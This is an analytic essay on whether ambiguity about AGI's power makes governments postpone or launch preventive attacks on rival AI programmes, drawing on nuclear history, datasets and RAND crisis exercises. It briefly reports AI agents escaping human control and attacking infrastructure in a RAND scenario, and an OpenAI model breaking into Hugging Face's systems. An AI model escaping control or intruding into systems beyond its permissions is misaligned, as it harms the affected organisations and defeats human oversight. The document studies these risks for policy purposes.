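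The political scientist Rachel Whitlark instead argues, in *Nuclear Beliefs* (2017) and her book *All Options on the Table* (2021), that leaders' choices depend on beliefs they already hold when a threat appears. These beliefs concern whether the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous in general and whether a particular adversary could be deterred once it had them. Kennedy was pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, while Lyndon Johnson was less alarmed. Comparing them is useful because they shared many advisers, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who remained attracted to the use of force under both. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Johnson finished his main studies around the time of Kennedy's death or later, and Kennedy probably never saw them.

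Prior beliefs matter more when the evidence is thin, so two leaders who dislike ambiguity equally may choose differently if they trust different advisers.

Relative power and the risk of retaliation can also explain much of the pattern. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility whose destruction would delay a bomb. China had several, spread across a vast country, and it could strike Taiwan and American bases in Asia. A programme with one exposed site is an easier target as well as a more predictable one, so ambiguity may have played no part in Israel's decisions to attack.

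### Attacks across many countries

A dataset can show whether such explanations hold beyond a few famous cases. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to do so when they thought the country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

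A history of violent conflict between two states was one of the strongest signs of danger. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated its coefficient at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and researchers who reran the original data and code in 2020 obtained the same result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the association is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. The rerun checked the arithmetic but not whether the dataset includes the right cases.

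The finding about retaliation and condemnation seems to conflict with some of the history. Fuhrmann reports that the United States held back from bombing North Korea and China partly because of the likely military consequences. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared condemnation. The finding and these cases could both be true if threat determines whether leaders consider an attack and the expected consequences determine whether they carry it out. An analysis that counts attacks considered together with attacks made would detect the effect of threat more easily than the effect of expected consequences.

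The data also do not measure ambiguity. Fuhrmann and Kreps's explanation depends on how threatening a rival seems, and a leader can feel threatened by a likely danger, a poorly understood one, or both. Fuhrmann also finds that authoritarian governments are more likely to be targets than democracies. He attributes this partly to autocracies' weaker domestic constraints and partly to their opaque institutions. If opacity encourages attack, that would support the idea that leaders act on the worst case, but an autocracy may also be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to how little outsiders know about it.

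Most actual strikes on nuclear facilities took place during wars already under way. Allied forces attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Fuhrmann's clearest examples of surprise peacetime raids before 2025 are Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A government already at war has much less to lose by adding a nuclear site to its targets, so the wartime cases are weak evidence of whether a leader would start a war over one.

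### Certainty in declassified documents

The political scientist Robert Schub tried to measure uncertainty directly in *Are You Certain?*, which examines 44 occasions between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations when American leaders could have used force. He collected about 850 declassified memos and meeting transcripts, averaging around 2,000 words per occasion, and used a dictionary of uncertain words to score how sure the president and advisers sounded.

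Schub expected the effects of certainty to depend on its source. If leaders have good reason to be sure of an opponent's strength, they can work out an acceptable bargain. If they are surer than the evidence allows, they may demand too much and end up at war. He expected unwarranted certainty to be more common when the State Department had little part in discussions, or when the president had no combat experience. The results supported both expectations, since the relationship between certainty and conflict depended significantly on each condition.

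State Department officials also sounded less certain than others discussing the same crisis. In a larger set of 61 American crises, up to the Carter administration, they again expressed more uncertainty, but were about as likely as civilians from the Defense Department to favour the more aggressive policy. A president who leaves diplomats out may therefore hear fewer doubts about the enemy's politics, but not necessarily fewer arguments for restraint. The planning for Iraq fits this pattern, since Bush's advisers misjudged how Iraqis would respond to occupation more than how their army would fight. Schub has since published a book on silenced advisers, *Wars of Ignorance* (2025).

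The scores do not separate risk from ambiguity. Whether the odds are well established or unknown, an adviser who calls an outcome "possible" sounds uncertain. Officials may also sound certain because they want to win an argument, and a president who has already decided on war may stop inviting doubts, in which case the decision causes the certainty. With only 44 cases, such explanations are difficult to rule out. To test the postponement prediction, researchers would need to score probability and analytic confidence separately. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq would allow this for that case.

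### Decisions that left no record

Attacks that nobody proposed leave few documents. A leader who finds the odds too unclear may never ask for a plan, so historians will not know that there was a decision to make. Israel, for instance, did not raid Algeria's nuclear facilities, which Fuhrmann attributes to the absence of a major war between the two countries. But outsiders would see much the same thing if Israeli leaders had judged early on that they knew too little.

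Relying on written records could greatly distort the evidence. Suppose 20 leaders face equally ambiguous threats. Fifteen dismiss the idea of attacking without writing anything down, three discuss it on record and wait, and two attack. A historian who relies on documents sees two attacks in five cases, or 40%, when the true rate is 10%. This selection hides postponement and makes worst-case action look more common than it is. It does not prove that ambiguity caused the 15 undocumented leaders to hold back, because many of them may have thought the threat trivial.

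Even serious planning can stay hidden for decades. Bundy wrote in 1988 that discussions of attacking China had been only talk, but documents that Burr and Richelson later obtained include contingency planning for air strikes and records of his own conversations about delaying China's nuclear programme. Robert Johnson's full study of the possible attacks was still classified when they published in 2000. American archives are unusually open, so any list of attacks considered is likely to include more American cases than Soviet or Chinese ones. The record is therefore least complete on the Soviet and Chinese decisions that would be most useful to a leader in Beijing weighing an attack on an American AGI project.

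## What analysts conclude about AGI and preventive attack

As far as is known, no government has had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project, so analysts reason from earlier preventive attacks, theories of war and their own expectations of the technology. They disagree sharply about the danger. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war is unlikely. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang wrote in 2025 that the leading AI powers can already deter each other by threatening sabotage. These conclusions depend on assumptions about what leaders will believe while AGI's power is still uncertain.

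### Arguments for restraint

In a later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive attack and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, quotes the four variables they used:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
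- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

Leaders in this framework weigh the benefits of an attack against its drawbacks. They attack if they expect a large shift in power that will leave them at the mercy of a hostile rival and think force can prevent it without unacceptable losses. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Clark adds that attacks become less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because states that fall behind will think they have time to catch up.

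Burdette and Demelash also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Nobody can check either judgement against earlier AGI races, because there have been none. "Low" could mean 1% or 10%, which is a large difference when the event is a war between nuclear powers.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a different reason to expect restraint. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and they think policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Leaders who think this way never consider an attack because they do not believe in the threat, which is different from postponing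 one until they know more. The same complacency could lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

This restraint might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect the risk of war to rise if it became clear that a rival's AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Leaders might then accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid a rival's decisive advantage, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis.

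In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would end nuclear vulnerability. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state with weaker conventional forces can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If leaders understand this, even those who take AGI seriously have much less reason to start a war just to avoid losing the AGI race.

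Fearon also suggests that advanced AI could make attacks less attractive by making their results harder to predict. Commanders who cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated their computer systems will have less confidence in any complex operation. He thinks this worry could be a mild force for peace if both sides share it.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone in AI at about the same time. They think that even a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large that lead was or how long it would last, and so would have less incentive to try to overturn the international order. This is close to the prediction that leaders postpone action under ambiguity.

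### Arguments for worst-case action

Sarah Kreps expects similar uncertainty to be dangerous. She draws on the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. When states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst, and striking soon can seem safer than facing a stronger enemy later. AI makes this worse because much of the progress is in code, data and private computing clusters, which outsiders cannot count the way they count missiles.

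Kreps's view is compatible with Vaynman and Volpe's if the two apply to different states. Doubt about the size of a lead could make the leading state hesitate to exploit it and make the lagging state fear that the lead is larger than it really is.

Kreps's historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, and to several near misses. Neither country launched a preventive attack on the other, so the period is better evidence that ambiguity produces crises than that it produces preventive war.

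Mueller's point about unfounded fear of a disarming strike also applies to AGI's other supposed powers. He lists four capabilities that enthusiasts attribute to AGI: military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, protection against a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an enemy's politics.

Mueller also compares the position of Chinese leaders expecting a decisive defeat in the race to Japan's in 1941, when strategic desperation led to a disastrous war. Such leaders would attack because they were nearly sure of decline, so this argument depends very little on ambiguity about AGI's power. Mueller does not think war is the likely outcome, because deterrence usually works and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. But he attributes major wars in large part to clever leaders who had reasonably good information and still decided badly.

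Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race to build superintelligence also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race raises the risk of great-power war. A government that races for these reasons cannot safely assume its rivals will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That assumption would be safer if the government were racing only for economic growth.

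Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. In their account, leaders believe that a rival's dominance would be intolerable, that they can detect a bid for it, and that sabotage is relatively easy. If every government knows this, none should try to achieve dominance.

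*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of preventive attack is not credible, because neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. The objection about the number of targets is strong, but the one about intelligence is weaker as a prediction because it assumes that leaders will demand good evidence before they act. The Bush administration invaded Iraq on the basis of confident but mistaken assessments, and a leader who follows the worst-case rule needs only one plausible estimate of the danger that is high enough.

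Small acts of sabotage are more likely than air raids because the attacker has little to lose. Mueller points out that when an attacker has almost nothing to lose, even a tiny chance of success gives little reason to refrain. In case A, a rival has a 5 to 35% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would mean a loss of 100. If a cyberattack has a 25 to 50% chance of stopping the programme, its expected benefit is between 1.25 and 17.5. If the attacker's total loss from carrying it out, including possible retaliation, is only 1, the benefit exceeds the loss even at the lowest estimate, so even a leader given to status-quo inertia would go ahead. Ambiguity does little to restrain this kind of attack unless the rival's response is also ambiguous.

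### Faster development as a remedy

Kreps proposes developing AGI faster and in ways other governments can observe, because shortening the period of ambiguity might reduce the danger. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that major governments and companies can see information such as one another's benchmark results and the scale of their training runs. Monitoring computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use could make development easier to observe. AGI might eventually help too, by simulating how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade, so that both sides could work from similar forecasts. Kreps concedes that a state that opened its programme could fall behind one that kept its own secret.

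Brundage's chapter in the same collection is in effect a reply, because he considers speed itself a cause of crises. During the Cold War, governments had time to develop the idea of mutual deterrence, build diplomatic contacts and agree on confidence-building measures. With AI, the strategic position could change within weeks or months. A leader who thinks the point of no return is that close may strike on incomplete information. Competition also encourages companies to cut corners. Brundage notes that two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months, whereas external testing now typically lasts days or weeks.

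Brundage thinks outsiders can make informed estimates of a country's computing power, since advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. It is much harder to tell what the computers are doing, and better algorithms let a developer get more from the same hardware. A leader could therefore have good information about a rival's data centres but very little about how close the rival was to AGI.

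The disagreement depends partly on how much speed raises the danger in each year. If the ambiguous period lasts ten years with a 1% annual chance of a preventive attack, the total chance is about 10%. If faster development halves the period but triples the annual risk, the total rises to about 14%. Halving the period lowers the total only if the annual risk less than doubles. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Kreps's remedy requires transparency as well as speed, and competition is more likely to produce speed alone. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts suggest that rapid progress may come long before any system for observing it.

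Brundage would instead set shared standards for safety and security, verify that states comply, and reward those that do. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten force against a state that broke the rules, such as one that removed human oversight from AI systems doing dangerous research. He distinguishes this from a strike prompted by fear, because the target would have violated a well-defined standard. Clear rules would also give leaders the threshold for action that MAIM lacks, although they would still have to decide whether a violation had occurred.

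### Doubt is not disbelief

Several arguments for restraint rely on leaders being unsure how powerful AGI will be. But whether doubt leads them to wait depends on the kind of doubt. Two leaders might both say that nobody knows what AGI can do. One, a sceptic, puts the chance of a rival gaining a decisive advantage at 2%. The other, an agnostic, thinks anything from 2% to 50% is plausible. In case A, attacking is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%. The sceptic therefore waits under any of the decision rules. The agnostic waits under status-quo inertia but attacks under the worst-case rule.

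The policymakers Rendall and colleagues describe are sceptics who wait because they think the danger is small, so their waiting is not evidence that ambiguity makes people cautious. It is also uncertain how many real policymakers resemble them. Senior American figures told Pruet and colleagues that they could not predict AI's future, and so sounded more like agnostics. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, maintains that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive.

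IAPS notes that scepticism may be more common among influential people in China. If they are wrong, their doubts could keep China from attacking while its own researchers pursue other approaches. Those doubts could also leave China's leaders with less time to react when they change their minds.

An agnostic's choice depends heavily on which possibilities count as plausible. Fearon shows that if a leader excludes nothing and assumes AGI could do anything that physics allows, there would be endless dire threats and no protection against them. The only rational course would be to destroy AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Fearon intends this as a reason to set limits before arguing about policy. For example, AGI could not travel faster than light. It also could not predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing coins in private, at least until the order went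 out.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have found viruses hard to imagine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They also cite a comparison that likens humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is fair against anyone who dismisses superintelligence merely because it is hard to define. But Fearon also gives specific reasons why a disarming strike would fail, and the virus example does not refute them. A leader could reasonably accept Fearon's limits on what AGI could do to a nuclear arsenal and still be very unsure what it could do elsewhere.

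The difference between doubt and disbelief creates a problem for anyone who briefs leaders. Clark asks whether experts should tell policymakers how powerful AI might become if this could make an attack more likely. He recognises that withholding the information sounds crazy, but he does not think the case for sharing it is conclusive. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential to an insecure rival, though he admits that companies have strong incentives to oversell it to attract investment.

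Keeping leaders uninformed about AGI would be an unreliable way to prevent an attack, because a sceptic who suddenly learned of a breakthrough would have had no time to study the alternatives to force. A briefing that covered both AGI's possible powers and the limits Fearon describes would be less likely to make a sceptical leader panic.

### Preparing for the worst case

A leader can take a worst case seriously without attacking because of it. In RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd ask governments to prepare. They recommend humility about competing AI strategies, because national security leaders may have to respond to major events this decade whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. They want Washington to anticipate difficult trade-offs and identify practical steps it can take now. In their view, leaders can plan without knowing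 the odds, because a surprise is possible and plans take time to make.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many long-term options open as possible, whatever course AGI takes. Their strategy does not aim to win the AGI race or to slow it.

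An extension of case A shows why an ambiguity-averse leader might like this approach. Suppose preparations impose a loss of 5 but reduce the loss from a rival's decisive advantage from 100 to 40. The rival's chance of success is still between 5% and 35%.

| Option | Smallest expected loss | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without preparing | 5 | 35 |
| Attack | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare and wait | 7 | 19 |

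A leader who follows the worst-case rule will attack if considering only the first two options, but will prepare and wait if the third is available. Preparing is slightly wasteful if the low estimate is right, but it removes most of the ambiguity about waiting. This result depends on the invented numbers, and resilience can be expensive in practice. Mueller notes that governments must pay for most defences in advance, private companies may resist losing efficiency, and attackers can concentrate on whatever remains exposed.

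The leading state can also reduce its rival's fear by demonstrating restraint. A rival may worry less about AGI itself than about a government that uses it to threaten the rival's survival. Mueller considers reassurances such as technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, greater transparency, and deliberately leaving some AI infrastructure open to attack. If such measures convinced the leader in case A that a rival's advantage would mean a loss of 50 instead of 100, the expected loss from waiting would be between 2.5 and 17.5. Waiting would then be better than attacking for every estimate of the odds, even though nobody had learned anything new about them.

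Restraint is hard to make convincing. Reputations change slowly, and Mueller expects foreign governments to believe actions over words when the two conflict. Fearon's commitment problem also applies, because a state that promises restraint before it has AGI may break the promise afterwards. Reassurance can also conflict with resilience, because a state that leaves its data centres exposed to reassure rivals cannot make them as safe as possible. But many resilience measures threaten nobody, so a government could start with those.

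Preparing to attack is more dangerous than preparing to withstand an attack. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. Stokes makes no technological judgement about whether or when AGI will emerge, but he argues that the US government should consider extreme measures if China nears AGI first, including strikes on the data centres that train and run its systems. Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama* ("A former Obama administration official") quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

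Much of what Stokes recommends is planning. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极* (2026) ("Extremely reckless"), a hostile article on a Chinese-language news site, relays his proposal that American agencies begin to assess what intelligence would justify such measures. Settling this in advance could restrain a leader by providing a standard of evidence to apply in a crisis. The article also reports that the arms analyst William Hartung considers it reckless to bomb data centres over what China may or may not do with them later. His objection applies to a strike that Stokes would allow, but not to studying what evidence would justify one.

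Planning can nevertheless make an attack more likely. Once officers have chosen targets and estimated losses, attacking may look less ambiguous than waiting. The rival also cannot tell a precautionary plan from one that a government intends to use. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Stokes's report as a call to begin preparing drills, whereas the Chinese article presents it as a proposal to attack civilian infrastructure. If Chinese leaders read the report as that article does, they could add American preparations for the worst case to their own worst-case scenario.

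### Would restraint survive clearer evidence?

If it became clear that AGI would bring a decisive advantage and that a rival was likely to reach it soon, leaders would face less ambiguity but would estimate the danger to be greater. Some reasons for restraint would disappear, though others might remain.

| Reason for restraint | Source | Effect of clearer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders think superintelligence is science fiction | Rendall and colleagues | Disappears |
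| A lead may be small or brief | Vaynman and Volpe | Disappears if the lead is plainly large and lasting |
| Force would fail or cost too much | Burdette and Demelash | Remains unless the attacker gains better means |
| The rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons | Fearon | Remains while those weapons can survive a first strike |
| A state that is behind can copy the leader | Mueller | Remains if copying is fast enough |

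The last reason may matter especially for China. Mueller thinks its leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, expecting that China could then put the technology to better use. An attack would damage the research that China hoped to copy, so espionage would be more useful. Clearer evidence of AGI's power would make copying more valuable, but it would also make being late more harmful. If a few months' lead proved decisive, this reason for waiting would disappear as well.

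In case A, restraint is fragile. If new evidence raised the estimates of the rival's chance of success from 5–35% to 45–65%, the expected loss would be 45 to 65 from waiting, 23 to 31 from preparing and waiting, and still 20 from attacking. Every decision rule, including inertia, would then favour attacking. Preparation raises the estimate at which an attack becomes attractive from 20% to 37.5%, so it can delay a decision to attack but cannot rule one out.

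The result is different if the rival has a secure nuclear arsenal. Suppose escalation would bring a loss of 200, as in case B, but its probability is between 50 and 70%. The expected loss from an attack would be between 100 and 140, which is at least as bad as certain defeat in the race, so the leader should wait however strong the evidence about AGI becomes. Fearon's case for restraint is therefore less vulnerable to new evidence than one that depends on leaders' scepticism, though it is a weaker argument against sabotage that seems unlikely to cause escalation.

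It also depends on leaders' confidence that the arsenals will remain secure. LawAI warns that if AGI endangered countries' ability to threaten a nuclear strike, they would adopt high-risk strategies to preserve it. Fearon accepts that the countermeasures he expects would take time and bring their own dangers. The most dangerous period could come after a government has seen convincing evidence of AGI's power but before it has finished protecting its deterrent.

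Clearer evidence might also affect the state that gets to AGI first. RAND's paper on the geopolitical risks of an AGI race raises the question of how such a state would respond to challenges to its dominance. That state would know more than anyone else about what AGI could do, and might be able to use it to find and disable a rival's programme. Its leaders could then see less ambiguity in both the danger and the attack than the leaders of a state that was falling behind. This may help explain why Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely than an attack to prevent one. If so, some of the risk of preventive attack would arise after much of the ambiguity had gone.

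Leaders may never receive evidence as clear as this. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. But the start of an explosion can look much like a temporary speedup. A leader could treat each advance as ordinary until a rival's lead was too large to overcome, or could mistake one striking result for the start of an explosion and attack.

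## AGI crisis exercises and the conduct of governments

No leader has lived through an intelligence explosion, so RAND has put officials and analysts into invented AI crises and recorded what they would advise. These exercises resemble a leader's position more closely than bets on urns do, but the participants' advice has no real consequences. The American and Chinese governments have already had to choose real policies while experts disagree about AGI, though they seldom explain how they judged the odds.

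### A cyberattack by an unknown attacker

Each exercise in RAND's "Day After AGI" series simulates a two-hour meeting of the president's senior national security advisers, with 10 to 16 players who need no preparation. A facilitator leads them through two turns of a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and asks what they would recommend. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 players included seven current or former top officials, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

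In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way around the world. The facilitators did not say who was responsible. All four groups wanted to find out, because their response depended on the attacker. Players considered an attack by China an act of war that required a forceful reply, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for that help.

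Players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps can pass even the unanimity test that produces status-quo inertia, because they are better than doing nothing under every theory of who attacked.

A second unknown, whether more attacks were coming, had the opposite effect. Players said it would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. By preventive action they meant stopping the rest of an attack that had already begun, not a preventive attack on a rival.

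An invented example shows how both reactions could come from the same dislike of ambiguity. Suppose the president's advisers put the chance that China is responsible at anywhere from 30 to 80%. Acting against China brings a loss of 20 if China is guilty and 80 if it is innocent, while cooperating brings a loss of 80 if it is guilty and 20 if it is innocent. Taking only no-regret steps until investigators identify the attacker brings a loss of 45 in either case. The largest expected loss is 62 from acting against China, 68 from cooperating and 45 from waiting, so a president who follows the worst-case rule waits. Now suppose waiting also risks further attacks, which could add up to 30 to the loss and which a prompt response of either kind would prevent. The worst case for waiting rises to 75, so the same president acts against China without knowing whether it is guilty.

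In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's digital systems. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted. But they were doing obvious damage, and all four groups tried to counterattack without waiting to learn their motives. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They were unsure how to carry out a counterattack, and they wished the government had already set up a back channel to China for such an emergency.

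A milder version of the first turn has since happened. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) blames both weak security at the leading AI companies and gaps in the rules that govern them. According to the newsletter Nonzero, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed that its own model had done it. That disclosure ended the ambiguity, but a hostile government would have little reason to make one. Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, said that the same intrusion by a Chinese model would have counted as cyberwarfare.

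Governments may rely on such disclosures even when nobody is hostile. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, one in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. The governments' knowledge in these exercises depended on what AI developers chose to share.

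### A rival's crash programme

Another RAND scenario is closer to preventive attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which American intelligence agencies learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

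Players had to decide for themselves whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims and quickly work out whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. But they recommended acting without waiting for the answers. Many suggested investing in American AI companies, relaxing energy regulations and giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

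Players' choices depended on what they already believed. Those who thought that the first to have AGI would gain a decisive benefit advocated a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Their view of that benefit also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI itself than about China were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

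Since everyone in a run heard the same briefing and faced the same unknowns, ambiguity alone cannot explain why their advice differed. The result fits Whitlark's argument that leaders' choices depend on the beliefs they hold when a threat appears. It also gives some support to the idea that leaders act on the worst case, if players who believed in a first-mover advantage were treating an unproven possibility as a fact. But they may have thought the advantage was likely.

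Players of another game, *Intelligence Rising*, have used force. The game typically has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and found that AI races tended to be destabilising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers think this concern has grown over time.

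These attacks resemble the desperation that Mueller describes, so unknown odds may have had little to do with them. "Sometimes" is also too vague to show how common such attacks are, and facilitators may remember a game with a war more clearly than one in which everyone waited.

### Varying what players know

To find out whether ambiguity changes decisions, researchers need to compare players who know more about a rival with players who know less. *Robot Insurgency* could not do this because every group began without knowing who had attacked. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial that varied how much players knew about a rival's AI capabilities. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the difference had no observable effect on their strategy.

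This is the most direct experimental evidence on the question, and it counts against the view that uncertainty makes leaders either postpone decisions or act on the worst case. The evidence is limited because games usually have too few players to detect moderate effects reliably. Players in 2023 may also have thought of AI as a modest improvement to existing forces, such as a faster way to sort satellite images. Uncertainty about that kind of improvement matters much less than uncertainty about whether a rival's AI can disable a nuclear deterrent.

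Other games suggest that ambiguity delays retaliation. In cyber crisis games described in a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind an attack. One player said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." Even someone with no aversion to ambiguity would have reason to wait, because retaliating against the wrong country would be a disaster and better evidence might arrive soon. The uncertainty in these games was also about who was to blame, whereas a government considering a preventive attack knows who its target is but not how far the target has progressed or what it will do with its power.

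### The limits of role-play

War on the Rocks warns that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. A real president can end a meeting without deciding anything, but players in a two-hour exercise have come to play and must recommend something to keep it going. Games therefore probably understate how often leaders postpone decisions.

RAND's format may also make waiting for information look better than it is. In *Robot Insurgency*, players got the answer to their main question a week later regardless of what they had recommended, but a leader in an AGI race may not get an answer.

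Fictional staff also presented the players with courses of action, and people who choose from a list may overlook something they would have thought of in a real crisis. RAND's researchers made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs of *Robot Insurgency*, so the groups may have differed because of those changes rather than because of the people in them. The exercise opens with deaths in an American city, so players faced a vivid danger and an ambiguous one at the same time, and either could explain their willingness to take disruptive action.

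Girven, a RAND researcher, presents the series as a source of feedback on how society might keep control of fast-moving AI, so RAND asks players which capabilities and plans they wish the government had. RAND did not design the series to predict what a president would do. The series now includes a cyber scenario called *Cyber Surprise*, and other scenarios have had more runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 119 participants in ten exercises about a pandemic caused by a virus that AI had helped to design. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games on economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. The larger numbers make those findings less dependent on a few individuals, but neither set of games is mainly about whether to stop a rival.

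Exercises can also influence the fears they are supposed to study. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises AI companies' rehearsals for the aftermath of a catastrophe, arguing that news media treat the scenarios as evidence of the threat. If Lawson is right, the availability heuristic may make a leader who has sat through a vivid exercise think the danger more likely, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. An exercise could still help by showing the leader alternatives to force before a crisis begins.

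### Presidential statements and talks with China

Leaders can easily make and reverse statements, so these are weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis, but they can show how a leader thinks about the odds. On 21 September 2026 President Donald Trump dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that he compared them to earlier predictions of doom and said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon. At the United Nations the next day, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026) reports that he promised to encourage the technology instead.

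Trump seemed confident that catastrophe was unlikely, rather than treating the odds as unknown. That makes him a sceptic about losing control of AI, though not necessarily about AI's power. Commercial interest and rivalry with other countries would also lead a president to oppose international limits on an industry in which his country is ahead.

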